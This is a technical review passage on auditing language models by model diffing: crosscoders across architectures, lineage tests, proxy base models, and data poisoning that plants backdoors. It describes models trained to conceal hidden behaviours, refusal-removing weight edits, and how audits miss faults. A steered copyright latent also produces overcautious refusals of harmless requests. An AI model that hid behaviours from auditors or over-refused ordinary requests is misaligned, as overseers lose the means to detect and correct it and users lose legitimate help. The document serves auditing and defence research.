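Diff Mining showed that token probabilities can reveal changes that sampled answers miss. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies the difference between two models' logits. On AuditBench, this method matched the results of rank truncation, which requires access to the models' weights.

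Outputs can also hide a change that has affected the whole model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was subtly harmful. This model can reason before it answers, and users can switch the reasoning off. Kaplan then asked 180 questions that tested whether it would decline resources or powers that its task did not require. The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

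| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect a change of about three points, but the version trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. Activation measurements showed a shift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training data. Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much, because the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers.

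This is a strong reason not to test a model in only one setting, but weaker evidence that outputs are inferior to activations. Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning off, and in that setting the shift also appeared in the answers. The activation measurements also tracked seven traits chosen in advance, so they were not a search for unknown changes.

Output methods clearly require fewer resources. The pipeline needs 1,500 answers from each model and a language model to read them, whereas the Gemma crosscoders needed 200 million tokens of activations. This advantage shrinks for small or rare changes. Kaplan calculates that detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

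Output methods also need less access, but they require either the older release or answers saved from it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within its first year, and a user who had saved no earlier answers could not compare the versions afterwards. Saved answers can serve as the reference when the prompts are fixed, but an agent that invents new prompts needs both models running. In either case, the models don't need the same architecture or a common base, so an auditor can also compare models from different companies.

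## Comparing models with no common base (2026)

An auditor can compare the answers of any two models, but comparing activations usually requires two checkpoints of the same model. A diff-SAE and the Activation Difference Lens both start by subtracting one model's activation from the other's. This works for a model and its fine-tune because fine-tuning leaves most directions in activation space roughly unchanged. Subtraction is impossible for unrelated models whose activations differ in size, and even when the sizes match, the result is meaningless because the same direction generally represents different things in each model.

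Subtracting one model's activations from another's is impossible when the models differ in width. An activation has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 entries, but each learned its own coordinate system from a random start. Suppose activations had only two entries, and "Paris" were (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. Subtracting would give (1, −1), a large difference, although both models represent the concept equally strongly.

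Training two models on the same data doesn't solve this. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compared two five-layer models trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. It concluded that a standard crosscoder overestimates what such models share, because the two decoder vectors of each shared latent had a cosine similarity near zero. But models trained separately can represent the same concept in unrelated directions, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. A concept that both models share would therefore give the same result. Cosine similarity was informative for base and chat models, but here it is almost no evidence of whether two latents match.

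### Pairing the tokens

Models also differ in how they divide text into tokens. "1989" may be one token in one model and two, "198" and "9", in another, so the fifth activation from one model may not correspond to the fifth from the other.

In February 2026, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken addressed these problems in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their program goes through both lists of tokens together. If the next token in each list spells the same text, it pairs their activations. Otherwise it keeps adding a token to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each side. In this example, those tokens are "1989" and "9", because the second model has not processed the whole number until it reaches the "9".

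If the two sides never match, the program keeps what it has paired so far and drops the rest of the text. On 1,000 sample texts, it reached the end of 99.2% of them for Llama and Qwen, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

The program also skips whitespace and special tokens, presumably including the markers that open and close chat turns. The method would therefore miss latents that are active mainly on template tokens, as many of Gemma's chat-only latents are, no matter how well it paired the rest of the text.

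### Latents reserved for each model

A crosscoder can compare unrelated models because it does not subtract their activations. A latent that represents Paris needs to be active at the same places in both texts, but its decoder vectors for the two models can have different widths and use different coordinates.

The crosscoder's bias towards shared concepts remains. In a blog post about the work, Anthropic compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reserved some latents for shared material. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced, also reserves some for each model. Its latents form three sets: A for the first model, B for the second and S for both. The reconstructions are

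ĥ_A = Σ z_i d_i,A (summed over A and S)

ĥ_B = Σ z_i d_i,B (summed over B and S)

and training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + α L_aux

BatchTopK again replaces a sparsity penalty. The last term revives latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens by training them to reconstruct part of the remaining error.

A latent in A reads only the first model's activations, and its decoder vector for the second model is fixed at zero, so the second model's error doesn't affect how training adjusts the latent. Suppose a latent could learn either a concept that exists only in Llama and would reduce Llama's error by 5 units, or a concept that exists in both models and would reduce each model's error by 3. In a standard crosscoder, the latent would learn the shared concept, because that reduces the total error by 6 units rather than 5. If the latent is Llama-only, Qwen's 3 units don't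 count, so it would learn the exclusive concept, which reduces Llama's error by 5 units rather than 3.

But if the common concept reduced Llama's error by 6 units, and no shared latent already represented it, the Llama-only latent would learn that concept instead. Blocking the gradient removes the pressure on model-only latents to learn shared concepts, but does not penalize them for learning one. A Qwen-only latent might learn the same concept, which would then look like two different concepts, each specific to one model.

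The sets of exclusive latents also have a fixed size. In the main experiments the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. Comparing Llama with an identical copy of itself would still give about 6,550 latents labelled as exclusive to each copy, so the number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how much two models differ. Decoder length can no longer rank these latents, because each one has a decoder vector of length zero for the other model.

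To check that the shared latents really matched the two models' concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken used them to translate steering vectors. They took a vector v_A that made Llama flatter users, found the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

v_B = Σ w_i d_i,B / Σ w_i

where w_i is the cosine similarity between d_i,A and v_A. Steering Qwen with v_B made it flatter users too. A vector for making things up also transferred, and both models invented Nobel Prize winners. These are selected examples, but it would be hard to get them if the shared latents were mismatched.

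### A test with known answers

The researchers first tested the DFC on artificial activations. They generated 2,048 concepts as random directions, with 2.5% (about 51) exclusive to each model and the rest shared. To imitate a different coordinate system, they applied a random linear map and then a shift to model B's concepts. They counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's vector was above 0.8.

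The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was greatest when there were fewer latents than concepts, as is probably the case for real models. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

The comparison with designated shared latents is less informative than it looks, because those latents must use the same vector for both models even though a random map has moved one model's concepts. The standard crosscoder is the fairer baseline.

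The false positive rate usually rose along with recall. Some latents in the exclusive sets represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. The size of the sets partly explains this. If a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% for each model, about 102 latents are available for 51 exclusive concepts, so about half of the latents must duplicate another latent or represent something else. A smaller set would contain fewer false positives but leave less room for rare concepts.

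### The exclusivity score

Real models come without a list of their exclusive concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a test that bypasses the crosscoder. They trained a linear map to predict one model's activations from the other's, and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector d into the other model:

d′ = W d + b

They steered the first model with d and the second with d′, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, ignoring loss of coherence. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect does not transfer at all.

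At moderate strength, a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated vector made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user", so the latent scored 5. A latent for legal time limits and problems made both models dwell on the word "problem" and scored 1.

The researchers randomly sampled 500 reserved latents per model from the DFC and took the 500 most one-sided latents per model from a standard crosscoder. From both sets, they kept the latents that were readable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's latents scored 5 more often, even though they were a random sample and the standard crosscoder's were its best candidates. Many of the standard crosscoder's latents scored 1. Both dictionaries explained 81.7% of the variance in activations. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the reserved sets collect latents that are hard to translate.

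But a latent can be hard to translate because the map is poor. The formula contains a possible source of error, the offset b. An offset belongs in the translation of a whole activation but cancels out of a difference between two activations, which is what a steering vector represents:

(W(h + d) + b) − (Wh + b) = Wd

If the researchers' code follows their formula, every translated vector contains the same extra component. In three of the five examples they published, the steered Qwen repeated phrases about "the user", whatever the latent meant in Llama. The extra component could explain this repetition, but so could steering too strongly.

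In a random sample of latents with a perfect score of 5, Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, while Qwen's included leap years, marriage customs and Django, a framework for building websites. Both models can surely discuss all of these, so a perfect score is a poor guide to whether the models behave differently.

### Political latents in Llama and Qwen

The researchers then looked for latents that correspond to real differences in behaviour. Earlier work had found that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), so they had some idea of what to expect.

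Qwen's reserved set contained a latent labeled "CCP alignment". Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about the significance of 4 June 1989. Weakening the latent made Qwen describe the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties, while strengthening it made Qwen say that the government had aimed to maintain stability and national unity. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries. Strengthening these made Qwen bring up the subjects when asked "What's on your mind?", but weakening them had no interpretable effect.

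Llama's reserved set contained a latent for American exceptionalism. When asked which nation was the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Moderately strengthening the latent made Llama rank the United States first in economic power, military power, innovation and several other fields. Weakening it had no notable effect.

Weakening the CCP latent changed Qwen's ordinary answers, so the latent helps produce the model's usual censorship. The American latent can push Llama towards boasting, but nothing indicates that it influences Llama's normal answers. When set to five times its natural maximum, it also made Llama respond to "Describe Italy" by describing the United States. The researchers took this as evidence that the latent is specific to America and not to national pride in general, but the result would also fit a latent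 that simply represents the United States as a powerful country.

Both latents had an exclusivity score of 5. Across 30 prompts, each had strong effects in its own model and almost none in the other.

### Copyright in GPT-OSS

The second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, produced an unexpected latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-OSS normally refuses to write out song lyrics or the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel, whereas the DeepSeek model tries to.

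| Latent | Found in | When strengthened | When weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | applies copyright rules to harmless requests | attempts the text but mostly invents it |
| ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | repeats that it is ChatGPT, once coherence has broken down | not reported |
| CCP alignment | DeepSeek model | praises government policy | gives more critical answers |

Strengthening the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was weakened, the model offered invented lyrics for a Taylor Swift song. The latent therefore controls whether the model refuses, not whether it remembers the text. Coherence also fell sharply, so some of the lost refusals may reflect general damage to the model.

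The copyright latent is the better demonstration of discovery, because nobody had told the researchers to look for it. The CCP latent in the DeepSeek model is a weaker replication than it seems, because DeepSeek built that model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, so it is related to the Qwen model in the first comparison.

### What "exclusive" means

The researchers limit their claim to representations. They claim that Qwen has a direction for the CCP's positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects what Qwen writes. Llama can still describe those positions.

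Even this narrower claim doesn't hold for much of the list. Both reserved sets contained latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreak attempts. The two models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler explanation is that the loss doesn't prevent a Llama-only latent and a Qwen-only latent from learning the same concept.

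The political latents do not appear to be duplicated, since the researchers found no latent for CCP alignment in Llama's set and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's. Because the method pairs the two models' tokens, an auditor could check each reserved latent for a counterpart in the other model's set that is active on the corresponding tokens, and discard the matching pairs. This would probably remove many of the duplicated safety latents and keep the political ones.

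DFCs can also make the opposite error and put part of a real difference in the shared set. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) tested them on two models with a known difference: Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. These models have a common base, so the test doesn't cover the problem of unrelated coordinates. Strengthening one reserved latent raised by 65 percentage points the share of answers in which the tuned model named an available tool. Strengthening 38 shared latents raised it by 62.5 points, so the shared set also represented much of the ability.

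The same study gives little reason to prefer a DFC to a standard crosscoder for such a pair. The standard crosscoder gained 57.5 points with two latents and 70 with 33. With only 40 prompts per test, none of these gains is clearly different from the others. The DFC's advantage was that it needed only one latent. Shportko and colleagues also knew which ability they were looking for, so they could rank latents by how much more active they were on text about tools. An auditor looking for an unknown fault couldn't do this.

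### Hundreds of candidates for a few findings

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that an auditor should accept more false positives to find more real differences, because missing a dangerous latent costs more than checking a harmless one. Their own counts show how much checking this requires. The table covers the comparison of Llama and Qwen:

| Reserved latents | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| In the dictionary | 6,553 | 6,553 |
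| Active and readable | 4,133 | 5,129 |
| Flagged as possibly harmful | 351 | 251 |
| Presented as main findings | 1 | 4 |

An auditor who picked 50 of the 602 flagged latents at random would have a 35% chance of seeing at least one of the five main findings, and about an 8% chance of seeing any particular one.

Whether recall should come first depends on how many candidates the auditor can check. Suppose one method flags 600 latents and has a 90% chance of including the harmful one, while another flags 100 and has a 60% chance. The first method is better if the auditor can check every candidate. But if the auditor can check only 50, picked at random, the chance of finding the harmful latent is 7.5% with the first method and 30% with the second.

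Automation makes the first case more realistic. The exclusivity test needs 66 short answers per latent (three prompts, 11 strengths and two models), or about 40,000 for all 602. A laboratory could run that many, since the researchers already sent Claude about 500,000 queries per experiment to label and assess latents. But the test would not show which latents are dangerous, since a latent for hiking trails also scores 5.

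Flagging shortened the list the most. In this step, Claude judged whether each latent's description sounded harmful, using instructions that named discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and several other concerns, plus a catch-all for anything else worrying. A latent for censorship was therefore likely to stay on the list, but a harmful latent with an innocent description was likely to be dropped. For example, flagging could easily have removed the latent for machine-generated text that helped reveal evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can use the crosscoder without knowing in advance what fault to look for, but the screening that makes its output manageable partly depends on that knowledge.

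Repeating the training also changes the list. The researchers trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen: three with 5% reserved for each model, one with 3%, and one with 1%. They found CCP alignment in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, the loans latent in three, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong latents in two each. Anthropic calls the findings "reasonably consistent", but the latents counted as CCP alignment had rather different descriptions. One covered authoritarian governments in general, and another covered China and North Korea.

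Running the method several times would help, because a latent with a 40% chance of appearing in each run has a 78% chance of appearing at least once in three runs. Each run would add hundreds of flagged latents to check, although many would repeat earlier ones.

### Where a difference came from

Differences between a base model and its chat version at least come from post-training, but Llama and Qwen differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training. The CCP latent might come from Chinese text in the pretraining data, from the way Alibaba filtered that data or from deliberate training on political questions. Anthropic therefore makes no claim about whether the developers intended any of these traits.

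The second comparison doesn't settle this either. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model might both have inherited CCP alignment from their common base, or each company might have added it separately. The copyright latent looks more like a product of post-training, because GPT-OSS often mentions a policy in its reasoning before it refuses. That evidence comes from the model's output, though, not from the crosscoder.

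The choice of reference also determines which traits appear. CCP alignment stood out in comparisons with two American models. If an auditor had compared Qwen3-8B with the DeepSeek model instead, the trait would probably have been among the shared latents, where nobody would have looked for it.

To find which training stage is responsible, an auditor would have to compare each chat model with its own base. This is possible for the political latents because Alibaba and Meta have released the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-OSS-20B.

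## Substitutes for a missing base model (2025 to 2026)

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B as open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as customisable by developers. But auditors who want to know what post-training changed have no base version to compare them with. The usual workaround is a proxy reference, a model used in place of a missing or untrusted base.

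In other cases the auditor has a possible parent model but can't be sure it is the right one. The people who upload a model may be mistaken or dishonest about what they trained it from, or may not say. Miqu-70B, which leaked from Mistral, turned out to derive from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

### Testing a claimed parent

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, confirmed Miqu's origin with a statistical test on the weights. The test calculates how likely the two models' similarity would be if they had been trained from separate random starting weights.

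The test relies on the fact that the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling the units and rearranging their connections to match doesn't change what the model computes. If two models had separate random starts, unit 17 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than any other unit. In a model and its fine-tune, the two units do resemble each other, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder them. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree. For unrelated models, every order is equally likely. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 24 times with four units and about once in 3.6 million with ten, and real layers have thousands of units.

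Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values (the p-value is the chance that two unrelated models would match at least this closely). The test can identify a model's origin even after a very broad update. It worked on Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount.

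A small p-value shows that two models share starting weights, but not which came first or whether one is the other's parent. Twelve of the 21 models were fine-tunes of Llama 2. They form 66 of the 69 related pairs, so most related pairs were siblings. An auditor could therefore confirm that a supposed base belongs to the right family and still have the wrong checkpoint. A large p-value doesn't rule out influence between two models, because the test counts a model trained on another's answers as independent, although it may have learned the other's faults.

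Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also shuffle its units after fine-tuning. A second test from Zhu and colleagues handles this by matching the units before measuring their similarity. Its output is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs and was almost zero for every related pair. The test also works on models of different sizes, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the smaller Llama 3.2 models came from.

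Both tests need the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead checks whether a model's outputs still reflect the order of the suspected parent's training data. For three of four fine-tunes of Pythia, a family of open models, the p-value against the true parent's training order was below one in 100 million. Against a close relative of the parent, trained on the same data with duplicates removed, it was never below 5%. A positive result can therefore identify the right parent among close candidates. The fourth fine-tune had a p-value of 0.64 against its true parent, so a negative result does not rule out a candidate. The method also needs the training order, which commercial developers rarely publish.

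### The error a proxy adds

Write X for the examined model, B for the checkpoint it was trained from and P for the proxy. Whatever the auditor subtracts, whether weights, activations or logits, the result is

X − P = (X − B) + (B − P)

The first term is the true change. The second is the difference between the true reference and the proxy, and it has nothing to do with how developers trained X. Suppose three latents have these average activations:

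| Latent | B | X | P | True change (X − B) | Error (B − P) | Measured (X − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tables | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| French text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Training changed only flattery, but the error is about 12 times as long as the true change, so an auditor who ranks latents by the size of the difference would put flattery last. The proxy's own level of flattery can even hide the change or reverse its sign. If its flattery latent averaged 1.3, the measured change would be zero, and if it averaged 1.5, the examined model would appear to flatter less than it did before training.

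The second term matters less when the true change has a distinctive shape. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, looked for public models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Such an edit often has a single dominant direction, so one of Hurtado's two measures is the share of the squared weight difference that lies in the largest singular component. For an edited Qwen3 chat model, this share was 1.0 when he subtracted the original chat model. When he deliberately subtracted the wrong reference, the pretrained base, the second term contained all of Qwen's chat tuning, but the share fell only to 0.77 and the audit still flagged the model.

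This result comes from one model, with a kind of fault that favours the audit. A habit learned from varied conversations would have no single direction that stands out from the chat tuning. Hurtado also found that the audit fails when the declared reference already has the same edit. He concluded that publishers should vouch for the reference, because uploaders could choose one that hides the fault.

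Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, show how much an auditor can learn when the reference is right. They fine-tuned four chat models on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of complying with harmful requests. To score an unknown model, they approximate its weight change as a combination of two known ones, the average change from purely harmful training, μ_C, and the average from harmless training, μ_N:

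W_X − W_B ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

score = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

The score, which was computed without running the model, rose with the harmful share of the training data, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. Training on the same harmful prompts with refusals as the answers gave much lower scores, so the score depended on what the models learned to do.

Subtracting a proxy P instead of the true parent B could distort the score. Suppose the true coefficients are 0.1 for the harmful direction and 0.9 for the other, which gives a score of 0.1. If the error B − P adds 0.5 to the harmful coefficient, the score becomes 0.6/1.5, or 0.4, and a mostly harmless fine-tune looks dangerous. An error in an unrelated direction would hardly affect the fit, but if the proxy has had more safety training than the true parent, subtracting it could easily make the fine-tune look like a move towards harmful compliance.

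### A prompted model as the reference

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, proposes using a model with a safety prompt in place of a base model. Its method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between the logits of the examined model and those of a reference. The simple version in Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* adds α times that difference to the examined model's logits, much as ALE does with the base model's logits.

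Where a base model was available, adversarial decoding matched rank truncation, the weight-based method, on AuditBench. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that rank truncation succeeded on 85–98% of model organisms trained on synthetic documents and 18–38% of those trained on transcripts. These rates are fairly generous, because an investigating model needed only one correct guess out of ten. Ordinary prompting succeeded on about 40% of the transcript organisms.

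The test also depends on the model disclosing its behaviour. Before concealment training, the document organisms disclosed theirs 59% of the time and the transcript organisms 10.5%. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that the document organisms still disclosed theirs more readily than the transcript organisms after that training. Rank truncation and amplification may therefore work mainly by weakening the concealment. If so, neither would help much with a behaviour that the model can't describe.

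The variant without a base model uses a reference that the workshop paper's abstract calls "safety-prompted". The paper reports that the method generalises to this setting, and suggests that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens but leaves them recoverable. The abstract does not specify which model receives the prompt, which affects how the result should be interpreted.

If it is the examined model itself, with a safety instruction s placed before the text x, the difference for a token v is

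logit_X(v | x) − logit_X(v | s, x)

Both terms come from X, so the comparison can reveal only what the instruction changes. Suppose a word that begins a harmful answer has a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 0.001% with it. At α = 1, amplification multiplies the 0.1% by 100, to 10% before rescaling, so the auditor will soon see the word. Suppose also that fine-tuning raised the probability of "chocolate" in a recipe from 0.5% to 5%. A safety instruction should not affect that probability, so it stays at 5% with or without the instruction, and amplification does nothing. Comparing X with its true base would have revealed the tenfold increase.

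Google DeepMind used the same property to plant behaviours by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction. The instructed behaviour should then have been the only difference for its agent to find. This is an advantage in a test, but in an audit the auditor has to guess the kind of fault before writing the prompt.

A prompted copy can still be useful for faults that the auditor can name. *BLOOM-WILT*, an auditing pipeline from 2026, reweights the examined model's output using the same model's probabilities under a prompt meant to bring out a given behaviour. Across four models and eight behaviours, it beat the baseline auditor in 30 of 32 cases. This is good evidence that the pipeline can find examples of a suspected behaviour, but it does not show that training introduced the behaviour.

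If the prompted reference is a different model, it may reveal the chocolate habit, but the identity applies in full and the comparison also includes every other difference between the two models. The two models must also share the same tokens, or the auditor must first align their vocabularies. With either reference, strong amplification can make the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very unlikely token may need enough amplification to cause this, and they avoid the problem by counting logit differences on fixed text.

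### Retraining a chat model into a base

Another idea is to undo the post-training. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, released a version of GPT-OSS-20B that behaves like a base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes it as a return to the pretrained version. The model's page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, says only that Morris fine-tuned the model "to function as a base model".

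Morris used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that change a layer in only a few directions, here 16. The adapter covers three layers and has about 60 million parameters, 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. He trained it to predict ordinary web text for 1,500 steps with 16 samples each. At 8,192 tokens per sample, that is at most 197 million tokens, about a thirty-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. He then merged the adapter into the model's weights.

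The published samples look like base model output. Given "Hello!", the model continues with a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. Given "google.com/", it continues with a long tracking address. These samples show that the model no longer responds to plain text in chat style, but they are weak evidence that the original base model has been recovered, because Morris had no original to compare it with.

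There is also evidence that the recovery was incomplete. According to the model's page, the rebuilt version still seems to work as an assistant when someone uses the chat template, though probably somewhat less well. A base model that had never seen the template would be unlikely to do this, so much of the post-training seems to have survived.

The arithmetic points the same way. If U is the change that Morris's training made, the rebuilt model is X + U, and using it as the proxy gives

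X − (X + U) = −U

The original base does not appear in this formula. In a weight comparison, the difference is zero, apart from rounding, in every layer Morris did not retrain, even if OpenAI's post-training changed that layer. In an activation comparison, the two models' activations are identical until the first retrained layer. An auditor would be measuring Morris's fine-tune, and would learn about OpenAI's post-training only to the extent that the fine-tune reversed it.

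Training on web text is unlikely to reverse some of the changes that matter most. It weakens habits that make web text harder to predict, such as answering a question when the text continues with another one. If post-training had taught the model to misbehave after a secret phrase that never appeared in the 24,000 samples, nothing would have trained the model to stop. Both models would have the fault, so the diff would not show it. Training on web text can also introduce new differences, like the pornographic words that increased when Kocher and colleagues diluted their fine-tuning data.

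Researchers could test the approach on a family with a public base, such as Olmo 3. They would retrain the chat model on web text, then measure whether its weights and its predictions on both chat prompts and web pages had moved closer to those of the true base. They could also plant a fault during post-training and check whether the rebuilt model had lost it. Retraining more layers on more text would probably remove more of the effects of post-training, but it would also move the model further from the checkpoint OpenAI started with.

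### An earlier release

Developers often make a new release by refining an older one, so the older release is an obvious proxy. If both come from the same base, the comparison gives the difference between two courses of post-training:

X − P = (X − B) − (P − B)

Suppose both releases learned to use tables, each with an increase of 3.0, while flattery rose by 0.3 in the old release and by 0.4 in the new one. Comparing the releases cancels the increase in tables and leaves flattery as the largest difference on the list, at 0.1. Both models also know the chat template, which removes one of the main problems in comparing a base model with a chat model. But the comparison misses three-quarters of the new release's increase in flattery, and it would miss the whole increase if flattery had risen no more in the new release than in the old one.

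The previous release is the right reference for an auditor who asks only what changed since then. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* lists surprising shifts between revisions as one reason for diffing. However, it is an error to treat the resulting diff as a list of everything post-training did.

The comparison is harder to interpret if the developer pretrained a new base for the new release. The difference then includes

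B_new − B_old

which may be larger than anything post-training did. With open weights, a lineage test can detect this, since two separately pretrained bases don't share starting weights. With a commercial model, the auditor usually has to take the developer's word for it.

### What each substitute keeps

The table shows what each reference leaves in the diff, what it cancels and what it adds. An unrelated model compared using a crosscoder belongs in the second row.

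| Reference | Keeps | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older checkpoint than the true parent | the true change | faults already in that checkpoint | the training between that checkpoint and the parent |
| A different model, prompted or not | changes that the other model lacks | traits that both models have | all other differences between the two |
| The examined model with a prompt | changes that the prompt reverses | changes that the prompt does not affect | other effects of the prompt |
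| A base rebuilt by retraining | changes that the retraining reversed | changes that survived it | effects of the new training text |
| An earlier release | changes since that release | changes that both releases share | habits that only the old release had, and any change of base |

The older checkpoint, if it exists, is the safest of these substitutes because the comparison includes every later change, although the list of differences may be long. No such checkpoint exists for GPT-OSS-20B, so an auditor would have to combine the others.

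Averaging over many different models is unlikely to be enough. In the earlier example, the error had a length of 3.6 and the true change 0.3. If the substitutes' errors were unrelated, averaging n substitutes would divide the error by the square root of n, so it would take 144 of them to reduce it to the size of the true change. Real chat models also share many habits that a base model lacks, and averaging doesn't reduce an error they all share. It makes more sense to use substitutes that miss different kinds of change, such as a prompted copy for suspected safety faults and an unrelated model for traits that no safety prompt would affect. It also makes sense to test whatever either comparison finds by steering or with fresh prompts.

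## When the base model may be compromised (2025 to 2026)

Even with the true base model, an auditor can miss a fault that the base already has. Suppose a chat model flatters users in 31% of the answers where flattery is possible, and its base model does so in 30%. The difference between them is only one percentage point. Comparing the chat model with a sound model that flatters in 1% of such answers would give a difference of 30 points.

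The smaller difference is also much harder to confirm. At the 5% significance level, an auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the one-point rise needs roughly 33,000 answers from each model, while about two dozen from each are enough for the 30-point gap. If post-training instead reduced the flattery to 20%, a diff against the base would list the drop as an improvement, although the chat model would still flatter 20 times as often as the sound one.

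Comparing the models' internals doesn't solve this. If a flattery latent is about equally strong in both models, it looks shared under latent scaling and cancels out of the activation differences that a diff-SAE takes as input. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's also removes whatever pretraining left in both.

### Three ways a base model can be unclean

Someone may have poisoned the pretraining data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data this takes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was writing gibberish.

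At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

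The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples worked about as well as before, so a large post-training dataset doesn't reliably dilute a backdoor hidden in it. When a backdoor comes from post-training data, the base model is clean and the right reference, but the backdoor is one change among thousands.

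Nobody has settled whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives full post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this in their 2025 study, and they call the earlier findings inconclusive. In one earlier study, gibberish backdoors seemed to survive supervised tuning and DPO, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. Another found that backdoors persist more often in large models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining. In the 2025 study, further pretraining on clean web text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. This gives some reason to hope that later training helps, but post-training is a different kind of training.

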